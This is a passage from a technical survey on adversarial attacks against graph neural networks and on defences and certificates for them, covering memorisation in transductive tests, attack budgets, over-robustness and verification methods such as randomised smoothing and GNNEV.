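$$L(f_\theta)=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(G)_i\neq y_i\big],\qquad L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)=\max_{\tilde G\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(\tilde G)_i\neq y_i\big]$$

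Now give the model a memory. The modified model f̂ keeps a copy of the training graph, and whenever it receives a graph at test time it swaps in the copy, so its output on any attacked graph G̃ is f(G). Proposition 1 follows at once:

$$L(f_\theta)=L(\hat f_\theta)=L_{\text{adv}}(\hat f_\theta)$$

If a GCN misclassifies 180 of 1,000 test nodes on the clean graph, the version with a memory misclassifies the same 180 under every attack. The result holds for any GNN and any budget, even one that lets the attacker replace every link.

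Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training, which looks for the weights that do best under the worst attack. Suppose that ordinary training has found weights θ* with the fewest mistakes on the clean graph, and that the attacker is free to change nothing. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\hat f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\hat f_\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, and so can always cause at least as many mistakes as the model makes on the clean graph. No model can therefore do better under attack than the best model does on the clean graph, and the model with a memory reaches that limit. Since ordinary training plus a stored copy of the clean graph solves the problem that adversarial training was meant to solve, a good score in this setting is not evidence that a model has learned anything about resisting attacks.

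Neither proposition holds in inductive learning, where the test nodes arrive in a new graph G′ after training and the goal is to minimise the expected number of mistakes over all the graphs that might arrive. A copy of last month's shop graph has no entry for a garden hose listed today, so the model has to use the links it is given, including any fake ones.

Remembering the clean graph still helps defend its older part. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out that a defender can easily undo changes to links between two training nodes, so their attack flips only links with at least one end among the nodes under attack. In practice, undoing such changes would also remove genuine new links that customers create between old products. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most when the data changes naturally and an attacker can hide among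 the changes.

The trick also fails against poisoning, because the defender's stored graph has already been attacked and replaying it reproduces the damage. To undo the attack, the defender would need a clean reference graph from before it, which many defenders lack. The propositions therefore do not apply to the poisoning tests of Pro-GNN and RSGNN, but they undermine claims of robustness to evasion on test nodes that the model saw clean in training.

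### Gains from self-training

No published defence had stored the graph itself or reached perfect robustness, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that information about the clean test nodes had leaked into training through pseudo-labels. Xu and colleagues had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a label for every other node. A second model then trains on all the nodes and treats these predicted labels, the pseudo-labels, as true. In transductive learning, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the first model labels the test nodes using the clean graph.

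To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with each technique, with both and with neither. Adversarial training used PGD attacks that could change 10% of the links. Self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. The pattern was the same for other models, for a 5% attack budget during training and for Citeseer.

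They also reached near-perfect robustness without an explicit memory by training GPRGNN, a more flexible model than a GCN, with pseudo-labels and practice attacks that could change as many links as Cora contains. It classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with the same budget. The most damaging of the four attacks they tried lowered accuracy only to 80.6%. The model had learned to match each node's features to its pseudo-label and ignore the links, which works as long as the attacker leaves the features alone and no new nodes appear.

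*Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation differently, counting a training node as memorised if including it in training raises the model's probability of labelling it correctly by more than 0.5. On synthetic versions of Cora, GCNs memorised more nodes as homophily fell, and none when all links joined nodes of the same class. Changing links according to the similarity of the nodes' features, much as the filters in the previous section do, reduced memorisation without hurting performance. Attackers often add links between classes, which lowers homophily, so attacked training graphs may encourage this kind of memorisation. However, the experiments on synthetic graphs varied homophily without an attacker, and remembering one label is a much weaker form of memorisation than storing a graph.

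### Results on unseen nodes

GPRGNN performed well in the fairer inductive setting too. It first computes a matrix H from the node features alone, using a small neural network, and then mixes in information from up to ten links away:

$$\text{output}=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,N^kH\Big)$$

Here N is the matrix of averaging weights from a GCN layer, and multiplying by it k times spreads information across k links. The model learns the coefficients γₖ, which may be negative. If only γ₀ is non-zero, the model ignores the graph. A GCN cannot learn to do this, because its rule for combining neighbours is fixed. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues call adversarial training with learnable coefficients "robust diffusion".

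The experiments removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph, so self-training could no longer leak anything about the test nodes. They used 20 labelled nodes per class and held back a tenth of all nodes for testing. The table gives accuracy before and after a PR-BCD attack that changed a number of links equal to 25% of those at the test nodes. Adversarial training used the same attack with a 20% budget.

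| Model | Training | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 38.0% | 82.5% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Self-training | 73.1% | 45.5% | 83.2% | 44.3% |
| GCN | Self-training and adversarial | 72.0% | 43.8% | 83.0% | 44.7% |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 55.4% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 45.9% | 83.5% | 46.6% |
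| GPRGNN | Self-training | 73.7% | 57.6% | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and adversarial | 72.6% | 64.3% | 82.5% | 69.0% |

Adversarial training did almost nothing for the GCN, which cannot adjust how it uses links. Adding it to self-training improved GPRGNN by about 7 points on Citeseer and 14 on Cora-ML. These are averages over three random splits with standard errors of about five points, so the Cora-ML gain is more convincing. The attack used the defended model's own gradients, which makes the test harder than one that uses attacks computed on another model.

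The benefit did not clearly extend to a graph of 169,000 papers. Training with a 5% budget changed GPRGNN's accuracy by only about a point under attacks with per-node limits. Under PR-BCD, it reduced accuracy by up to two points if the attacks used in training had per-node limits and by up to six if they did not. All the graph's training nodes already had labels, so self-training could not contribute. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues had more success with a 10% training budget. An attacker then needed twice as many changes to push accuracy below that of a model that does not use links.

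Stronger attacks may also shrink the gains. EvA replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of links to flip, and scores them by how far they lower the model's accuracy. It then combines the best candidates, changes some links at random, and repeats. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested EvA inductively because of the memorisation argument, and report an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack. Accuracies measured with PR-BCD therefore probably overstate the models' robustness.

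### Global and local budgets

A global budget limits the total number of changes but not where the attacker makes them. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, where they equate 5% of the edges with 798 changes and the average node degree is 5.68.

The figure of 798 is double what it should be if one change means adding or removing one undirected link. As 5% of all edges, it implies a total of 15,960, which is about the number of nodes in Cora-ML (2,810) multiplied by the average degree (5.68). That product is the sum of degrees, which counts each link twice. So 798 is the number of adjacency matrix entries that can change, and a 5% budget allows changes to about 399 links. The experiments are not affected, because their budget formula divides the sum of degrees by two. The argument also still holds, since 399 is 70 times the average degree. An attacker could replace both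 neighbours of a two-link node with four flips, and could do this to 99 nodes.

Attackers do concentrate their changes on individual nodes. When Gosch, Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes it flipped had received more changes than they had links. Researchers who attack one node at a time rarely allow far more changes than the node has links, but a global attack has no such limit on each node.

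A local budget closes this gap by also limiting the changes at each node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues set it to half the node's degree, rounded down, and to a quarter on the 169,000-paper graph. Their attack, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), differs from PR-BCD only in how it brings the proposed changes back within budget. Finding the closest set of changes within thousands of separate limits is hard, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It sorts the proposed flips by estimated value and accepts each one only if the global budget and the local budgets at both ends still have room.

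Suppose nodes a, b, c and d may each take one change, and the attack ranks the flips a–b, a–c, b–d and c–d in that order. It accepts a–b, skips the next two because a and b have already had their one change, and accepts c–d. With the local limits off, LR-BCD did about as much damage as PR-BCD, so the greedy rule seems to weaken the attack only slightly. With the limits on, a 25% attack reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 48.5%, compared with 38.0% without them.

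How strict a local budget is depends heavily on the formula, especially for nodes with few links:

| Links at the node | Half the degree, rounded down | The degree | The degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. LR-BCD may change at most one link at each of these nodes, and its budget rules out any direct attack on a node with a single link. A real attacker who controls a few accounts has no reason to spare a new product just because it has only one link. Nettack's usual budget, the node's degree plus two, is too generous, because it always lets the attacker's links outnumber the original ones.

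The argument for local limits in training is based on what the model learns with and without them. On every citation graph for which Gosch, Geisler and colleagues plotted coefficients, GPRGNN trained against unlimited local changes had large coefficients mainly at zero and two steps, and coefficients close to zero at odd numbers of steps. After two steps, much of a node's information has returned to it through its neighbours, so this model relies mostly on the node's own features. Training with local limits preserved more of the model's ordinary use of links.

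The accuracy figures support the argument less well. Against LR-BCD at 25%, the model trained without local limits scored about two points higher on Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, and about two points lower on Citeseer. It also scored 79.9% on clean Cora, as high as an ordinary GCN. Jin and colleagues got only 62.1% from features alone in a different set-up, so the links probably still contributed a good deal to the model's accuracy.

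Gosch, Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing a local budget, and leave the choice to experts on each application. Ideally, the budget would allow changes only up to the point where any more would alter what the node really is.

### When the true class changes

Anyone can check that a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat, but changes to a graph are harder to judge. If a product loses its links to rakes and plant pots and gains links to dog leads, the new links are real evidence that it is a pet product. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) asked how often permitted attacks change the evidence enough to change the true class. A model that keeps its original answer after such a change is wrong, although standard tests count it as robust.

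Their definitions compare the model f with a reference classifier g, which stands in for the truth. Both definitions require f and g to agree on the clean graph. The attacked graph is an adversarial example for a node if f's prediction changes but g's does not, and an over-robust example if g's prediction changes but f's does not. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, but every permitted change to the graph that alters g's prediction for a node the classifier got right produces an over-robust example. The model with a stored graph behaves in the same way, because it ignores genuine changes along with fake ones.

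Real graphs lack a perfect reference classifier, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they do not, so each node has on average about 3.2 neighbours of the same class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. Each node has 21 features, drawn from a normal distribution around its class mean. The two means, μ and −μ, lie K standard deviations apart, so K sets how informative the features are.

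Because the rules that produced the graph are known, so is the best possible classifier for a newly added node. This is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the links and the labels of the existing nodes. With a standard deviation of 1, and leaving out a negligible term for absent links, it computes

$$s_v=2\mu^{T}x_v+(n_1-n_0)\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of neighbours in each class, and chooses class 1 if the score is positive. Each added link to the other class, or removed link to the same class, shifts the score by about 1.44 towards the wrong answer. It makes no difference which node is at the other end. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove that these two kinds of change are the fastest way to alter the Bayes classifier's decision.

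The features of a typical node contribute K²/2 to its score. At K = 1 that is 0.5, about a third of what one link contributes. A node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other then scores about 3.4, and adding three links to the other class reduces this to −0.9. The node has four links, so the degree-plus-two budget would allow six such additions. The table gives the share of test nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch, Sturm and colleagues used the whole budget to add links to the other class.

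| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with links | Class changes: one link | Class changes: degree | Class changes: degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

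When links matter for classification, Nettack's usual budget is large enough to change the correct class of most nodes. At K = 1, a classifier that resisted every such attack would misclassify nearly all nodes. Budgets equal to a node's degree have a less extreme effect, partly because they often leave the evidence from links nearly balanced between classes, so the node's features decide the correct class.

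To measure over-robustness, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues counted how many changes a model withstands relative to each node's degree, and then how many it withstands before the Bayes classifier changes its prediction. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.8, 20% of the measured robustness is over-robustness. All six GNN designs they tested were over-robust. For a GCN at K = 0.5, with each node's degree as the attack budget, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under an attack that links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack, which chooses links that do more damage to the model.

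GNNs respond too little to links with similar nodes of the other class. A GCN infers a neighbour's class only from its features, so a neighbour with misleading features barely changes the GCN's prediction, whereas the Bayes classifier uses the neighbour's label directly. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along links, also uses these labels. Applying it to the GCN's predictions reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on clean data. It may help less on the usual citation benchmarks, because almost every neighbour in the artificial graphs has a known label, while a GCN on Cora typically trains with 20 labels per class.

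Gosch, Sturm and colleagues also proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They combined the losses from ordinary mistakes, adversarial examples and over-robust examples on a newly added node. If g is the Bayes classifier and the models under consideration include it, any model that minimises the combined loss is itself Bayes-optimal. This is because the Bayes classifier makes the fewest ordinary mistakes, and its other two losses are zero because they measure disagreement with g. The theorem does not establish that a GCN or any other common GNN can represent this classifier. Minimising only the two robustness losses does not guarantee Bayes-optimality either. A model that is always wrong has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require it to be right on the clean graph.

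The phrase "true class" can mislead here. A hose is still a hose after someone links it to fifty dog leads, and a shop would want the model to keep classifying it as one. The added links change which class the evidence best supports, if we assume the links are genuine. A model cannot give different answers for an attacked hose and a genuine pet product if their features and links are identical. But if attacks are common, the best policy is to rely on links less than the Bayes classifier for clean graphs does, and some of what the measure counts as over-robustness would then be justified.

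Gosch and colleagues cannot measure over-robustness on real graphs because they have no reference classifier for them, but they take some results as a sign of it. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction stayed the same for half of the nodes with a single link, even after each gained more than ten links to similar nodes of one wrong class. On artificial graphs, models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the test allowed for changes of class, which is some reassurance about older results. The order could change considerably when the attacks were weak.

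### When a change is unnoticeable

Some researchers limit attacks by what a defender would notice rather than by the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues required Nettack to preserve the degree distribution. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues show that an attack can satisfy this constraint and still turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. For example, an attacker could take a link between two garden products and a link between two pet products, and swap their ends so that each garden product is linked to a pet product instead. Every node keeps the same number of links, so the attacker can repeat the swap across the graph without changing the degree distribution.

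The same method defeats degree assortativity, which measures whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree, if the attacker swaps links whose ends have matching degrees. A third measure compares each node's features with those of its neighbours. According to Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, this measure works well against injected nodes, which tend to stand out, but attacks on existing links hardly change it. An attacker who picks similar nodes from another class can keep it almost constant while changing the target's most probable class.

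Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested four measures of this kind on Cora: two based on degrees, one on how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one on feature similarity. They used PGD to generate four times as many fake links as the budget allowed, then chose, one at a time, those that raised the measure least. This reduced the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect and became more effective for two of the measures. The scores also stayed near zero until the fake links amounted to 5% to 12% of the original number of links, and none was statistically significant below 10%, so a typical 5% attack on Cora would pass all four measures.

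All four measures compare the attacked graph with the original, so a defender who could calculate them exactly would already have a clean reference graph and could restore it. In practice, a defender might compare the graph with an older snapshot, but would have to allow for genuine changes made since it was taken.

Jo and colleagues propose HidenSeek, a learned measure of how noticeable an attack is. A GNN scores every link by how likely it is to be fake, and the attack counts as noticeable if fake links tend to be scored as more suspicious than genuine ones. The scorer outperformed eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons, and removing the links it flagged improved the accuracy of other defences. Calculating HidenSeek requires knowing which links are fake, so researchers who design attacks can use it, but defenders can use only the scorer. The Bayes classifier is used to test something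 else, whether an attack changes a node's most probable class. An obvious attack may not do so, while a single well-placed link can without looking suspicious. Jo and colleagues note that the Bayes approach works only on synthetic graphs, where the optimal classifier is known, and that extending it to real graphs is difficult.

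## Guarantees from certificates and exact verification

Experiments with known attacks give only an upper bound on accuracy against a worst-case attacker. A certificate proves that a node's prediction stays the same on every graph the attacker could produce within a stated budget, including graphs that no known attack would find. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, so the defender need not assume that the attacker is unaware of the defence. The defender must still assume that the attacker stays within the budget, because the guarantee does not cover changes outside it.

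### What a certificate covers

As before, B(G) is the set of graphs that the attacker can make from G within the budget. A certificate for node v establishes that

$$f(\tilde G)_v=f(G)_v\quad\text{for every }\tilde G\in B(G)$$

Suppose B(G) contains every graph with up to two added links. A certificate for the garden hose then proves that adding one or two links cannot change its predicted category, but adding a third link, or adding one link and changing a word, still could. The certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If a model put every product in the garden category, every node could be certified, however many changes B(G) allowed.

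Many papers report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and has a certificate for. This share is a lower bound on accuracy against a worst-case attacker.

### Randomised smoothing

The most general technique, randomised smoothing, treats the GNN as a black box. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapted it to graphs. The method makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with probability p₋ and adding each missing one with probability p₊. The GNN classifies the target node in every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. From a million copies, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound on that class's true vote share, with 99% confidence. The method then calculates the lowest share that an attack within the budget could leave, and certifies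 the prediction if that is more than half.

That last step uses only the vote share and the two probabilities. Suppose p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 and 95% of the copies vote "garden", and that the attacker first deletes one of the hose's links. Random deletion had already removed this link from 80% of the copies, and after the attack all copies look like those. In the worst case, all the votes against "garden" (5% of the total) came from that 80%, making up 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of its votes. The "garden" vote therefore stays at or above 93.75%.

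Now suppose the attacker adds a link instead. Random deletion removes it from 80% of the new copies, which then vote as before. The other 20% contain a link that appeared in none of the original copies, so nothing is known about how the GNN votes on them, and the bound has to count them all as hostile. The guaranteed vote is only 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. For r changes, the two bounds are

$$\text{deletions: }1-\frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}\qquad\qquad\text{additions: }p\,p_-^{\,r}$$

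| Changes | Guaranteed vote after deletions | Guaranteed vote after additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 41.8% | 8.2% |

The same vote certifies ten deletions but only two additions. Even a unanimous vote would certify at most three additions, because 0.8⁴ is below one half.

Raising p₊ would help, because some of the original copies would then contain the attacker's link. But real graphs are sparse. Adding 1% of the missing links to Cora-ML would give each node about 28 random neighbours, while the average node has fewer than six real ones. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues set p₊ for links to 0.002%, which adds about 79 links to the whole graph, and p₋ to 40%. With those settings, a prediction can be certified against a single added link only if fewer than about 17 copies in a million are classified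 differently from the majority.

Some nodes are hard to certify because they are actually fragile, not because the proof is weak. Most nodes have few links, so an attacker can often change their predicted class by adding a few more, and no valid certificate could cover the nodes where this works. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNN designs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in links.

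Using separate probabilities for randomly adding and deleting features still makes a large difference. For a GCN certified against feature changes, setting both probabilities to 10% gave certificates that covered an average of 2.03 additions or 2.03 deletions. Adding with probability 1% and deleting with probability 80% raised the averages to 4.94 additions or 12.65 deletions. Without random additions, the averages were 2.14 additions or 18.66 deletions.

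Certificates for deletions can also cover links that an attacker has already added. If the attacker added five links, the clean graph is five deletions away from the one the defender sees. A certificate for five deletions therefore proves that the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean graph, and the defender doesn't need to find that graph. This works only for evasion, since the proof treats the trained model as fixed.

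The guarantee applies to the voting model rather than the original GNN, and smoothing may fail to certify a robust node. Smoothing does not need clean features if the budget includes feature changes, and it does not assume homophily. Bojchevski and colleagues certified link changes on Cora-ML and feature changes on graphs up to the size of Pubmed. Certifying a Cora-ML node took about half a second.

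### Exact verification with GNNEV

An exact verifier settles every case it finishes, either by proving that no attack exists or by producing one. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) introduced GNNEV, which turns the question into a set of constraints for a commercial solver. Each feature becomes a variable with a lower and an upper limit. Each link that the attacker may add or delete becomes a yes-or-no variable, and further constraints cap the number of changes overall and at each node. Others reproduce the arithmetic of the trained GNN, layer by layer:

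$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W_1^{(k)}h_v^{(k-1)}+W_2^{(k)}\,\text{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}+b^{(k)}\Big)$$

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and aggr is the rule that combines their values. The final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the current prediction. If the solver proves that no values satisfy all the constraints, the node is robust. Otherwise, the values it finds describe an attack.

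GNNEV supports sum, maximum and mean aggregation. Earlier exact verifiers handled only the sum. The mean is harder because each added or deleted link changes both the total and the number it is divided by.

Solvers work faster when each variable has a narrow range, so GNNEV first calculates how far the attacker could push each value. Suppose a node has one permanent neighbour with a value between 0 and 1, and two removable neighbours with values between 2 and 3 and between 3 and 5. The attacker has a budget of one change, which can be removing one of those two or adding a neighbour with a value between −3 and 4 or one between −2 and 2. A calculation that ignores the budget puts the mean of the neighbours' values between −1.67 and 3.33. Respecting the budget narrows this to between 0.5 and 3.25.

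GNNEV also starts with the last layer of the network and adds earlier layers only if it cannot yet prove robustness. This reduces computation because the number of nodes involved grows quickly with each step away from the target.

Liu and colleagues tested GNNEV on two graphs used in fraud research. The Amazon graph has 11,944 users with 25 features each, and the Yelp graph has 45,954 reviews with 32 features each. They trained three-layer GNNs and sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each graph, each with 2 to 200 nodes within three incoming links. They balanced fraudulent and genuine nodes as far as the data allowed.

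They found that changing one feature could cause wrong predictions in up to 75.8% of tasks, each of which verified one node. This figure is for the most damaging feature in GNNs with mean aggregation. In each run, one feature could take any value between the lowest and highest in the data, while the other features and all links stayed fixed. On Yelp, 13 of the 32 features could each flip the predictions for half of the sampled nodes.

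These figures don't estimate how often fraudsters would succeed. Some features may be hard to manipulate across their whole range, and the count includes genuine nodes that the change made look fraudulent, a result fraudsters rarely want. GNNEV's constraints can also let the feature vary at every node within three links of the target. Liu and colleagues do not state that they restricted the change to the target, so reaching 75.8% may require editing many accounts at once.

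A more realistic test on Amazon changed only the username length, which could vary from 1 to 10. This was enough to flip the predicted class of 29.1% of the sampled nodes for the GNN with mean aggregation, which had classified 97.55% of its test nodes correctly.

Most nodes that lost their robustness to link changes did so within three changes. The deletion tests let the attacker remove any existing link, but the addition tests allowed only one randomly chosen missing link per node, because the problem becomes much harder as the number of possible links grows. A node that passed the addition tests could still be vulnerable to any of the thousands of omitted links, including the most misleading ones, which a real attacker would look for first.

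### Guarantees against poisoned training data

Poisoning changes the model's weights, so a certificate has to cover every model that training on the altered data could produce. One approach is to train many models so that each poisoned item can affect only one of them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to graphs. Its method, ST-GPA, assigns each link to one of k groups by a fixed formula based on the features of the two nodes it joins. It then trains a separate GNN on each group and takes a majority vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs vote for "garden" and 249 for the runner-up, the attacker has to change more than 125 votes, and therefore more than 125 links, to alter the result. The same argument applies to labels.

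More groups allow larger certified budgets but leave each GNN with less data. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 links among 800 groups gives each GNN about ten links. With 80 groups of labels, each GNN learns seven classes from about ten labelled nodes, and the vote's accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on everything.

ST-GPA therefore fills in the missing data. To replace labels, it spreads the known ones along links, trains a GNN on the result and adds that GNN's most confident predictions. To replace links, it joins nodes that a first GNN confidently places in the same class. These steps generally raised accuracy back to 70–80%, but they depend on homophily. The features must also be clean, because they determine which group each link or label belongs to.

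A certificate for links is useful only if its certified accuracy exceeds the ordinary accuracy of a network that ignores links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that an earlier certificate based on the same voting idea does not meet this standard. Their own can, but often by a narrow margin. In their experiments, the network without links reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, against 78.8% for an ordinary GCN. On Citeseer it was more accurate than the GCN, with 70.4% against 67.5%. The GCN's lead was larger on Pubmed, at 83.7% against 73.1%, which leaves more room for a certificate to improve on the network without links.

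A different approach analyses training mathematically. An infinitely wide neural network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose optimal solution satisfies a known set of equations. Replacing the inner training problem with these equations turns the bilevel poisoning problem into a single problem that a solver can handle. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this to give guarantees against poisoned features. Its method, QPCert, also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also changes the test node's features.

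QPCert requires clean links and labels, a set of nodes known to be clean, and a limit on how far the attacker can move each remaining node's features. Within small limits, it could certify some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, and GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a neural network that does not use links. QPCert's bounds become loose as the limit grows. The solver needs more computation as the number of labelled nodes increases, so the experiments on real graphs used only 10 or 20 per class. The largest graph, a two-class part of a Wikipedia network, had 4,660 nodes.

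*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), extends the approach to labels. With two classes, each label is either +1 or −1, so the method (LabelCert) can rewrite the problem without approximation, which makes its answers exact for infinitely wide networks. On a small social network, flipping one particular label cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%.

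LabelCert also offers collective certificates, which cover all test nodes together. Suppose an attacker can change the prediction for any one of ten nodes by reversing a single label, but each node requires a different label. Checked separately, none of the ten is robust to one reversal. But an attacker limited to one reversal can change only one of the predictions, so a collective certificate would count nine nodes as safe. This matters for poisoning because the attacker has to choose a single set of changes before training. Using these certificates, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that for most designs robustness stopped falling over a middle range of attack budgets, which earlier attacks had not revealed.

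Both methods describe idealised networks. Their guarantees hold with high probability for finite networks that are wide enough, but ordinary GNNs can be narrow. For example, the GCN that Bojchevski and colleagues certified had 64 units in its hidden layer.

| Method | Changes covered | What must be clean or known | Graph sizes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Links, features or both, after training | Clean training data; budgets for additions and deletions | 2,810 nodes for links, 19,717 for features |
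| GNNEV | Links, features or both, after training | The trained weights; which links can change; the range of each feature | 45,954 nodes, with at most 200 near each fraud-graph target |
| ST-GPA | Labels, links or both, before training | Clean features; homophily; a budget | 169,343 nodes for labels, 19,717 for links |
| QPCert | Features, before training or in a backdoor attack | Clean links and labels; some nodes known to be clean; a limit on feature changes; a very wide network | 4,660 nodes |
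| LabelCert | Labels, before training | Clean features and links; a budget; a very wide network | Graphs with at most 100 to 200 labelled nodes |

### Bounds on expected robustness

Another kind of guarantee concerns average behaviour. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) links a GNN's expected robustness to feature attacks to its weight matrices, and uses the result to design a more robust GCN called GCORN. A simple bound on how far changes can spread through a GCN shows why the weights matter:

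$$\|f(\tilde X)-f(X)\|\ \le\ \|\tilde X-X\|\prod_{l}\|W^{(l)}\|$$

Here f gives the scores before they are converted to probabilities, and ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ is the largest factor by which layer l's weights can stretch an input. Averaging over neighbours with the usual GCN weights cannot increase the overall size of a change, and neither can setting negative numbers to zero. If two layers can each triple a change, a feature change of size 0.1 can shift the output by at most 0.9. With two orthonormal weight matrices, which do not stretch their inputs, the shift is at most 0.1. GCORN pushes its weights towards orthonormality during training.

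The defender has to assume that the links are clean and that the attacker can make only small changes to the features. Abbahaddou also derives a bound for attacks that change both links and features. The simple bound above needs only the weights, so it is not especially hard to compute for a large graph. But a bound on expected robustness does not certify any individual prediction, and even a small shift in the output can change the predicted class of a node whose top two classes have almost equal scores.

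### Certified budgets and real attackers

Critics can fairly object that the changes these proofs cover look little like real attacks. In the product graph, a single account can create dozens of links, but smoothing certified only two additions in the example above. Fraudsters can also add nodes by opening new accounts, which none of the methods in the table covers. Gosch, Chen and colleagues cite a smoothing certificate for injected nodes, but it does not apply to the changes their own certificate covers.

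The sets of allowed changes can also be too large. Liu and colleagues found attacks on a molecular graph that produced chemically invalid structures, so a model can fail verification because of inputs that could never occur. Larger budgets may also include changes that alter the true class, in which case an over-robust model would get a better certificate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also designed an attack that makes certificates less effective without disproving them.

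The case for certificates is that heuristic defences may not survive future attacks, and Bojchevski and colleagues argue that defenders should never assume they will. No new attack can break a correct certificate, so it ends the cycle of attack and repair for the changes it covers. Attackers can still go beyond those changes, however. For example, if a certificate covers only two added links, an attacker who can easily add a hundred can exceed its limit.

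A certificate is therefore most useful when something outside the model enforces the attack budget. A shop can limit how many reviews an account may post, staff can check labels before training, and a website can restrict the length of usernames. Without such a limit, the certified budget is only a guess about the attacker, much like the guesses behind the defences that certificates are meant to replace.

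## Experiments that remove one assumption at a time

Most defences lack a certificate with stated assumptions, but researchers can still find out what a defence depends on by breaking one of its assumptions on purpose and measuring how much accuracy it loses. In and colleagues did this for defences that repair the graph. They argue that these defences make three narrow assumptions: node features are clean, attacks on links are moderate, and clean graphs are available from outside. They measured the effect of noisy features and heavy attacks, rejected the use of outside graphs as unrealistic, and designed a defence called SG-GSR to work without any of the three assumptions.

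### Adding noise to the features

In the main experiment, Metattack first changes 25% of the links. In and colleagues then add normally distributed noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, to all the features of half the nodes. The models train on the damaged graph with labels for 10% of the nodes and are validated on another 10%. The table gives average accuracy on Cora over three runs. SuperGAT is the ordinary GNN that SG-GSR builds on.

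| Model | No attack | Metattack | Metattack and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 85.4% | 62.6% | 56.5% |
| SLAPS | 75.1% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Pro-GNN | 82.9% | 70.7% | 47.7% |
| RSGNN | 85.1% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| GEN | 83.9% | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| CoGSL | 80.2% | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| STABLE | 85.1% | 79.0% | 52.2% |
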